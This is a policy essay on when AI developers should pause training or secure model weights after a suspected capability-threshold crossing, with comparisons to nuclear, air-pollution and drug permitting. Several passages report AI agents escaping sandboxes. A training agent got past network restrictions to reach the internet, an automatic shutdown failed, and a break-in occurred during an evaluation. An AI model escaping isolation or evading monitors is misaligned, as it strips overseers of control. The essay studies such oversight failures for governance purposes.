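If a legal duty applies only once a model is confirmed to have crossed a capability threshold, it can take effect weeks after the developer first suspects the crossing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had already tightened its controls on the suspicion alone, but a law tied to confirmation would not have required it to do so during those 25 days.

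A legal deadline that started running at every odd result would cause constant alarms, and signals look clearer afterwards. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A court would examine the same signals to decide what the company knew and when.

A law could avoid much of this argument by setting separate deadlines for two kinds of steps. A suspicious score would start the clock on steps that are easy to take and reverse, such as limiting access, and a confirmed crossing of the threshold would start it on more burdensome ones. Alternatively, a company can presume from the start that a model may reach a given risk level, so that nobody has to establish what the developer knew about that level. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company was already planning as though new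 models could pose a "high" risk, one level below Critical.

### Pausing work and securing the weights

When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule covers a model's behaviour, but a developer could treat a suspicious test score the same way, with a limit of days instead of minutes.

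A developer that stops a training run should also restrict how staff and agents use the latest checkpoint. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work job by job and prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure systems. This priority makes sense because a developer needs that research to end the pause.

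A pause makes the weights easier to protect, but doesn't protect them by itself. During training, the weights sit on thousands of connected chips. Once training stops, the developer can move them to encrypted storage with no network connection and erase the other copies. In the example, this might take days, while strong security for a model in use takes nine months. Nobody can use the model while its weights are stored this way.

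The developer could also delete the weights. Under the EU Code of Practice, a company's security duties for a model last until the company publishes or securely deletes the weights. Deleting them on 15 March would waste almost $90 million of chip time at Heim and Koessler's prices.

Evaluators can't repeat the tests while the weights are locked away, and testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing should therefore resume first, in a more tightly isolated environment than before. The new tests must also measure how far the model is above the threshold, because that determines how strong its security must be.

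### Measures 4.2 and 7.6 of the EU Code

Measure 4.2 is the Code's main rule for this situation. A company that has signed the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon won't be, the company must act before it proceeds. According to the text from the Future of Life Institute, it must:

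- hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary;
- add safety or security measures;
- repeat the whole risk assessment.

The wording on foreseeable risk matters most during training. In the example, the developer can't wait to confirm that the model has crossed the threshold if tests suggest it will likely do so within weeks. Measure 4.1 adds that the developer must allow a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose last three forecasts were too low should therefore find a risk unacceptable sooner than one with a good record.

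A company doesn't have to stop just because its model crosses a threshold. It has to stop only if the risk is unacceptable, so a company with strong security already in place could carry on. The company judges this itself, and Measure 4.2 doesn't require the AI Office's approval before it resumes. The Commission can use its enforcement powers if it disagrees, but it first has to learn that the model crossed the threshold.

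Measure 7.6 helps when a model proves more capable than forecast, but only after release. It requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, new tools or better test methods. If the company changes a released model, it must finish the new assessment and report before it offers the changed version. If outsiders discover an unexpected ability, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days after it is confirmed, though a company acting in good faith can get up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report.

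A model still in training may have no Model Report to update, because the first one is due only at release. The AI Office may still learn that the model has crossed a threshold, because if the crossing undermines the company's Safety and Security Framework, the company must review the Framework early and send the Office any update. But the Code sets no number of days for this review, and the update may describe general procedures without mentioning the test result.

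The Code sets much firmer deadlines once something has gone wrong. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code doesn't require similarly fast notice to the regulator that a model worth stealing exists.

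Companies' own documents may leave a further gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and California law, applies its risk process to models released outside the company, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. An unreleased model that could help someone build a biological weapon seems to fall outside it, although OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework covers that danger.

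### Crossings found in training, in use and after release

The later a developer finds the crossing, the less it can undo.

| Where the developer finds it | What it can still stop | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Further training and all use | Theft of an earlier checkpoint |
| In internal use | Access by staff and agents | Actions the model has already taken |
| After release on the developer's own servers | Access for some or all users | Attacks already carried out with its help |
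| After release of the weights | Only the release of later versions | Every downloaded copy |

Internal use can reveal behavior that tests miss, because the model works for longer and on messier problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It could do this quickly because only its own staff had the model.

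A company that hosts a released model can still block a feature or a group of users, though customers may depend on that access by then. A company that has published the weights can take down the download page, warn the owners of vulnerable software and hold back the next version, but it can't recall or control the copies on other people's machines. The Code's options of withdrawal and recall would have almost no effect in this case.

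The forecast made before an open release has to cover everything that other people will later do with the model. Suppose a model scores 50, the threshold is 60, and outsiders' fine-tuning and tools will add 15 points within a year. If the developer hosts the model, it can restrict access as the score approaches 60. If it has published the weights, nobody can limit access when the model reaches 65. Open release therefore needs a wider safety buffer than hosting, even when the current score is the same.

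### What companies promise when safeguards aren't ready

Promises to pause predate all of the laws. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause development or deployment if the matching safeguards were not in place. By December 2025, METR had found that nine of twelve company policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, which do not address the theft of a model during training.

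OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High capability level, and even during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of it dates from 2023.

Google DeepMind was on both of METR's lists. But it may choose its safeguards late, so a promise to halt could lead to a long pause while it builds them.

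Anthropic has changed its promise the most. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but in February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the February version, Anthropic still promised a delay if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

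This reasoning is strongest for a long halt to all research and weaker for a short pause to secure one model's weights, because anyone who steals the weights gets a leading model whatever Anthropic's rivals are doing. The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check than the old one, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe about their competitors.

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November, Anthropic had decided to delay its next large training run. Amodei wrote that month that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise concerns Anthropic's work as a whole and gives little guidance on what the company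 would do about one model with an unexpected score.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A model can develop an ability that no one aimed for, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had not trained the model specifically for cyberattacks, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws in software but almost always failed to turn them into working attacks, while Mythos Preview often succeeded.

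Nearly all of the predecessor's exploit attempts failed, so its scores would have provided little basis for a forecast. Anthropic does not appear to have published a numerical forecast, which means outsiders can't tell how far the new model exceeded the company's expectations.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. This worked as an interim safeguard because the weights stayed on systems that Anthropic controlled. It reduced misuse by customers, but state hacking agencies still had a strong reason to steal the weights.

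### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, gives the date as 2 September.) OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

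The second held, but detection did not stop the run. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run. It failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its teams should pause such activity within 30 minutes if they couldn't clear the alarm.

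OpenAI stopped the affected run and later widened the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. To end the pause, it required proof that it had closed the gap and further attempts by its own testers to break the system. Training resumed on 1 October. The company said it would begin a new run with more work on alignment rather than restart the affected one.

It also changed its controls:

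- Training of its leading models no longer has access to the live internet.
- A continuing campaign looks for other ways in which a model could escape its isolated environment.
- A central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, and also stops the output if the system itself fails.

The last change addresses the broken shutdown, though the 35 seconds begin only when someone, or some program, decides to act.

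Eleven days were enough for these repairs because they mostly involved software and network settings, but building a secure facility would have taken longer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### Who may restart training

OpenAI itself decided to resume. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These may not have been serious enough to justify a longer pause, but they show why a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its repairs are complete.

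An outside reviewer would have to approve a restart on incomplete evidence or refuse every request. During the pause, OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Review would also take time, and a regulator that needed four weeks to assemble its experts would have more than doubled the length of the September pause.

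The reviewer could be ready sooner if it already worked inside the company, as Anthropic's outside evaluators now do. A law could then let the developer stop training without permission but require an outsider's agreement to restart. The developer should also be able to resume low-risk work, such as testing, before it has permission for the full run.

A federal rule of this kind looks unlikely in the United States for now. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that members of Congress have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But in September President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

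### Whether a duty to stop discourages testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers discourage testing. This concern is stronger for a duty to stop, which can halt a company's most valuable project.

The example shows how the incentive works. Suppose that the law requires training to stop after a confirmed crossing until strong security is ready nine months later. The idle chips would cost about $315 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the security another $100 million. Suppose also that the delay costs $1 billion in lost business. With a 15 per cent chance of crossing, a developer that builds nothing in advance faces an expected cost of

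0.15 × ($315 million + $100 million + $1 billion) ≈ $212 million.

Building the security beforehand costs $100 million, so the duty to stop gives the developer good reason to prepare. This assumes that the developer's tests always detect when a model crosses the capability threshold.

| Share of crossings that the tests find | Expected cost of not preparing |
|---|---|
| 100% | $212 million |
| 50% | $106 million |
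| 25% | $53 million |

A developer whose tests miss three out of four threshold crossings saves money by not building the security. Making a stop more expensive gives honest developers more reason to prepare, but it also gives dishonest developers more to gain from testing badly.

Some of this incentive exists without any law, because customers, investors and employees also punish delay. OpenAI still investigated Astra when it could have left the question open. A company also has reason to learn what its model can do, since an undetected ability might be turned against its own systems. But OpenAI chose the scope and length of its pauses, and the people who decide how thoroughly to investigate would be more afraid of a compulsory stop of unknown length.

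Legislators can make developers less able and less inclined to avoid tests that might force them to stop. They can set the dates and minimum quality of the tests, so that the developer can't choose whether to run them. They can also let outsiders repeat the tests, and limit the response to a suspicious score to a short, predictable pause, with the weights offline, while evaluators check it. A developer that has already built the safeguard would need to stop only briefly, if at all. Penalties for hiding or avoiding a result would have to exceed the cost of stopping, which in the example is more than a thousand times the maximum fine under California's SB 53.

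## Permits that other industries grant on predictions

For decades, American regulators of nuclear power, air pollution and medicines have let companies go ahead based on predictions, because nobody can watch a reactor run before it is built or see what a drug does to people before someone takes it.

| What the company wants to do | Prediction | Who checks it | What may begin | If the prediction fails |
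|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a reactor in two steps | A reactor of this kind can run safely at this site | The nuclear regulator, before construction | Construction, but not operation | No operating licence |
| Build a reactor under a combined licence | This design will be safe if the company builds it as described | The nuclear regulator, before construction | Construction, then operation once the plant passes preset checks | No fuel until the company fixes the fault |
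| Alter a power plant or factory | Emissions won't rise significantly | The owner, though the regulator may object | Construction without a permit | Fines and new pollution controls |
| Try a new drug on people | A low dose will be reasonably safe | The drug regulator, within 30 days | A small trial | A halt to the trial |

### Building a reactor with safety questions open

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company obtains a permit to construct a reactor, builds it, and then applies for a licence to operate it. The company can apply for the construction permit before it has finished the design.

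The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can still grant the permit under a rule called 10 CFR 50.35. According to the January 2025 text on FindLaw, it must first find that:

- the applicant has described the design, including its main safety features;
- the missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in a final safety report;
- the applicant has identified any safety feature that needs more research, and has a research programme to settle the open questions;
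- there is reasonable assurance that the research will settle them by the latest completion date, and that the plant can run at the site without undue risk.

The permit doesn't approve the safety of any part of the design unless the applicant asks for that approval. The NRC can demand progress reports on the research, and it must review the final design before the plant operates. A company that predicts its reactor will be safe must therefore also list what it doesn't yet know and show how it will find out in time.

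Three trade unions challenged an early version of this rule in a case over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a new type of reactor that produced more nuclear fuel than it used. The government's safety advisers were noncommittal at best, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, granted a provisional construction permit in August 1956. After long hearings, the AEC found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely there. It admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release.

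The unions argued that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960. In the ruling, available on Justia, the judges thought it "plainly probable" that a company allowed to build the reactor would also get a licence to run it.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961). It held that the AEC could make a tentative safety finding before construction and a definitive one before operation. The Court reasoned that because reactor technology was changing so fast, engineers might solve open problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider its investment when deciding whether to license operation. Even with a licence, the reactor would reach full power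 only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless project.

The AEC did license the reactor, which started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added late in the project as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The reactor was running at a small fraction of full power, and operators shut it down by hand before any abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. It restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972, after the AEC declined to extend its licence.

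The accident shows the value of safeguards that work when a prediction fails. The reactor stood inside a steel shell designed to contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was stronger than any explosion the experts thought likely. The accident doesn't prove that the unions were right about the timing, because the stricter review before operation also missed the fault.

### Combined licences with preset checks

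The two-step process is risky for companies because they can finish a plant and then face a new dispute over its design. The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) added another route, known as Part 52. According to an NRC notice on vLex, Part 52 lets the agency settle safety issues early and encourages companies to use standard designs.

Under Part 52, one combined licence replaces the construction permit and the operating licence, as CustomsMobile's *Construction permits* sets out. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out during construction, with a pass mark for each. A pass mark might be the amount of water a pump must deliver per minute. The company can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every pass mark.

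Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, received its combined licence in February 2012 with 398 such checks. The NRC made the final finding in August 2022. The NRC had already approved the design, so most of the checks were only to confirm that the company had built what it promised. If a pump fails its test, the company can repair and retest it without reopening the whole safety case.

The NRC has kept the two-step route for designs that aren't ready for a combined licence. By June 2026, federal regulations included Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, according to eCFR's *Construction permits*. Part 53 repeats the main conditions of 10 CFR 50.35, including the research programme and the deadline. CustomsMobile's *Finality of construction permits* shows that a permit under Part 53 still doesn't approve the safety of design features by default. TerraPower, which is developing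 a sodium-cooled reactor, has obtained a construction permit. NABTU, a federation of building-trades unions, welcomed the permit.

### Air pollution and the owner's projection

New Source Review, a programme under the US Clean Air Act, requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of air pollution. Plants that existed when the programme began in 1977 need one only if the owner makes a "major modification", a change that would significantly increase emissions. The permit can be very expensive because it requires modern pollution controls.

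The owner predicts the plant's highest annual emissions over the five years after the project, or ten years in some cases where the project increases capacity, and then subtracts the plant's past emissions. The owner can also subtract any increase that the old plant could have produced anyway and that is unrelated to the project, such as emissions from extra output to meet growing demand. For sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year is significant.

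The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), a federal appeals court decision, explains how the owner's duties depend on the result:

| Projected increase, after subtracting demand growth | Duty |
|---|---|
| 40 tons or more | Get a permit and install modern controls |
| 20 to 40 tons | Report the projection and monitor emissions for at least five years |
| Less than 20 tons, but 20 or more with demand growth added back | Keep a record of the calculation |
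| Less than 20 tons, even with demand growth added back | None |

An owner's duties can depend on how it explains an expected increase in emissions. An owner that expects emissions to rise by 100 tons needs a permit if it attributes 50 of those tons to demand growth. If it attributes 70, it only has to report and monitor, and if it attributes 90, it only has to keep a record.

### The DTE Energy decisions

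In March 2010, the power company DTE began a $65 million overhaul of one unit at its coal plant in Monroe, Michigan. The day before work started, it told the state that it expected the unit to emit an extra 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Each figure was about a hundred times the threshold for requiring a permit. DTE attributed the entire increase to demand growth rather than the overhaul, so it did not seek a permit, and the Environmental Protection Agency sued.

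A trial judge ruled that the EPA had to wait until it had data on actual emissions after the overhaul. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. It held that the EPA could sue over a projection that broke the rules, such as one that used a threshold of 400 tons instead of 40, but could not require owners to get their projections approved before construction. The majority called this a "project-and-report" system. It thought owners had good reason to be cautious, because an owner who guessed too low could face large fines and have to add pollution controls later in a second, more expensive building project.

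Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that letting the EPA ask a court to stop construction because it disagreed with a forecast was the same as requiring approval in advance. DTE reported that the unit's emissions fell in the first full year after the overhaul. Schoonover (2015), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, instead called the decision flawed because it let the EPA challenge a projection only on narrow procedural grounds.

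The same three judges heard the case again in the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), and each wrote a separate opinion. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey would have allowed the EPA to examine whether the facts supported DTE's claim about demand growth, for which DTE had given no evidence. The unit already ran whenever it could, but breakdowns kept it idle almost 20 per cent of the time. The overhaul would allow it to run at least 12 more days a year, so some of the extra pollution would come from the project. When the EPA reran DTE's own computer model, the model predicted that demand would fall.

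Batchelder voted with Daughtrey only because the 2013 decision bound her. Judge John Rogers, who had written that decision, dissented because he feared the EPA would end up approving projections in advance. DTE therefore lost this appeal, but no majority agreed on how closely the EPA may examine a projection. According to Daughtrey's opinion, all three judges accepted that low emissions afterwards can't excuse a projection that broke the rules. A law on AI forecasts would also have to judge the quality of a forecast separately from its outcome.

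### The present policy on projections

The EPA has since changed its policy with each administration. Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, told staff not to second-guess an owner's projection unless it contained a clear error, such as using the wrong threshold. When an owner had followed the procedure, the EPA would normally sue only if actual emissions rose significantly during the five or ten years of monitoring. Owners could also base a projection on their own plan to keep emissions down. Regan (2022) withdrew the policy under President Biden. Zeldin (2025), in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, restored it, and it still applies.

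Under the policy, the EPA has chosen not to bring cases that the Sixth Circuit would still allow, and another administration could choose differently. An owner that files a weak projection today may therefore have to defend it years later to a less lenient EPA.

Other changes have favoured owners too. Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that lets owners count a project's emission cuts as well as its increases at the first stage of the test. A project that adds 60 tons at one boiler and cuts 30 at another can then count as an increase of 30 tons, which is below the threshold.

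In May 2026, the EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) proposed letting companies build parts of a facility that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, before they have a permit. *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns* (Waters, 2026) notes that the EPA did not appear to have made the rule final by mid-September. The NRDC Action Fund's campaign letter *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* objects that regulators will find it very hard to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a site. Douglas made the same objection 65 years earlier.

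The EPA doesn't let a company justify its choice of pollution controls by citing "equity in the ground", meaning work it has already done, according to *Recent New Source Review Guidance Updates*, a summary by the consultancy ALL4. ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to "Begin Actual Construction" Definition* adds that the EPA has asked for comments on prohibiting such arguments under the new rule. A ban would stop companies from making the argument openly, but officials would still know how much money was at stake.

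### First doses of a new drug

Before a company gives a new drug to people in the United States, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. The application contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

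To choose the first dose, researchers commonly start from the highest dose that did no significant harm to animals. They convert it to a human dose and divide by a safety factor, usually ten. For rats, the standard conversion divides the dose per kilogram of body weight by 6.2. If rats tolerated 62 milligrams per kilogram, the highest first dose would be

62 / 6.2 / 10 = 1 milligram per kilogram.

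The company then tests the drug on progressively larger groups. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to a few hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. The company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that may be due to the drug, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can halt a trial at any stage by imposing a clinical hold.

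A British trial in 2006 showed why the pace of dosing matters as much as the dose. The drug being tested, TGN1412, had caused no apparent harm in monkeys at 50 milligrams per kilogram. The standard formula divides a monkey dose by 3.1 and then by a safety factor of 10, so it would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 milligrams per kilogram in people. The researchers gave only 0.1. All six volunteers who received the drug still had a violent immune reaction, which the monkeys had not had, and suffered organ failure, though they survived. Staff had given the doses about ten minutes apart, so every volunteer had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. European guidelines later called for a longer wait between the first volunteers.

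The safety factor failed because the prediction was wrong about the kind of effect the drug would have, and a somewhat lower dose might not have helped. Waiting longer after dosing the first volunteer would have spared the other five.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of these industries can make predictions more easily than AI developers can. Each ton of sulphur in coal produces two tons of sulphur dioxide when burned, so a plant without filters that burns an extra 2,000 tons of coal containing 1 per cent sulphur emits another 40 tons of the gas, enough to reach the threshold. The dispute at Monroe was about why the plant would run more, not about the chemistry. An AI developer can calculate training compute with similar confidence, but has no equally reliable rule for predicting from it how skilled a model will be at cyberattacks.

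Drug companies' position is closer to that of AI developers. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work as well as earlier tests suggested. The FDA still lets trials begin, because small early stages limit how many people a wrong prediction can hurt.

Reactors and drugs also take much longer to develop than an AI model takes to train. Vogtle 3 took more than ten years to go from licence to final finding, and most drugs spend years in trials. Regulators can hold hearings, and researchers can settle open questions, while that work goes on. A four-month training run leaves little time for either. In the running example of 2 × 10^26 operations, a 30-day review with the chips idle would waste about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The same review would cost far less if the developer applied while still planning the run.

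The most important difference is that a half-trained model may already be dangerous and worth stealing. A half-built reactor can't melt down because it has no fuel in it, and a concrete pad doesn't pollute. For weight security, building the data centre therefore resembles building the reactor, and pre-training resembles loading the fuel. If lawmakers treated training as construction and saved the strict review for release, they would repeat the timing problem, because the model may need protection before then.

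### Staged approval of a training run

An AI law modelled on nuclear licensing would require a developer to get one approval before it builds or reserves its computing cluster and another before it begins pre-training. The regulator could grant the first approval with some questions still open, as 10 CFR 50.35 allows, but only those that can "reasonably be left for later". For AI, the test could be whether the developer can still build the relevant safeguard once it has the answer to the open question.

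In the example, the developer can wait until November to decide how many tokens its evaluators will use, because it can change that number quickly. But it must choose between basic and strong security by 1 April, nine months before training starts. A research programme that produces a better forecast in November would be too late for that choice.

A regulator could also approve training in steps, like the power increases planned for Fermi 1 or the phases of a drug trial. It might allow the developer to train up to 5 × 10^25 operations, then 10^26, then the full amount. At constant speed, the two stops would come after 30 and 60 days of training. Together they would waste about $70 million of chip time if each took a month, or about $12 million if each took five days. Tests and staff would have to be ready beforehand.

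The FDA's approach, in which a trial may begin unless the regulator objects by a deadline, would keep such stops short. But it works only if the regulator can judge the evidence by then. The AEC's approach is safer when the regulator is short of staff, because work can't proceed until the regulator approves it, though developers would have to wait longer.

Proceeding in steps limits harm from use better than harm from theft. A company can widen access to its model much as a drug company widens a trial, and stop while few people are exposed if a serious problem appears early. It has no such control over a stolen copy, so the strongest security must be in place before the step in which a crossing might occur.

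Staged approval could work even in a field as immature as AI. The AEC had granted only nine provisional permits for experimental power reactors when the Supreme Court approved its methods, and it was still learning how to judge them. Staged approval is most useful when nobody can predict confidently at the start. Its weakness is the momentum that Douglas described. A regulator could reduce that momentum by putting the hardest decision before the most expensive step.

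### Preset checks and records of projections

Preset checks like those in a combined licence would suit AI safeguards well. Before training, a developer and a regulator could agree that the system holding the weights must not send out data faster than one megabyte per second, or that an emergency shutdown must work within a minute. An inspector could then test both. The developer would know what it had to achieve, and neither side could change the standard after a bad result.

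Preset checks are less dependable for a model's capabilities than for equipment. A pump that passes its test delivers enough water, but a model that fails a cyberattack test may pass it with better tools. Part 52 also works best when companies build the same design repeatedly, whereas AI developers change their methods with each generation. A regulator would therefore need the right to add tests during a run, which would give the developer less certainty than a company with a combined licence has.

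New Source Review offers a simple way to keep records of forecasts without treating every developer alike. Its duties grow as the projected increase approaches the threshold. An AI law could do the same with the chance of a crossing, using invented limits:

| Forecast chance of crossing | Duty |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Keep the forecast and the data behind it |
| 1 to 10% | File the forecast and report checkpoint results |
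| Above 10% | Have strong security in place before training |

The DTE case shows why such a record must include the forecast before any subtraction and evidence for each amount subtracted. A developer might predict a score of 65, above the threshold of 60, and then subtract 15 points because it expects outside software to provide that part of the gain. Without evidence for the 15 points, the developer would, like DTE, be using an unsupported explanation to lower an inconvenient forecast.

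Two parts of current air pollution policy would work badly for AI. First, when predicting a plant's emissions, the owner may count its own plan to keep them down. That is reasonable because the owner runs the plant, but a developer's promise to do little post-training wouldn't bind someone who stole the model's weights. Second, the EPA usually waits for a measured increase in emissions before it sues. This works for pollution because instruments can measure emissions, and an owner can stop further pollution by adding controls later. But a weak test can miss a model's abilities altogether, and a later order can't bring back stolen weights.
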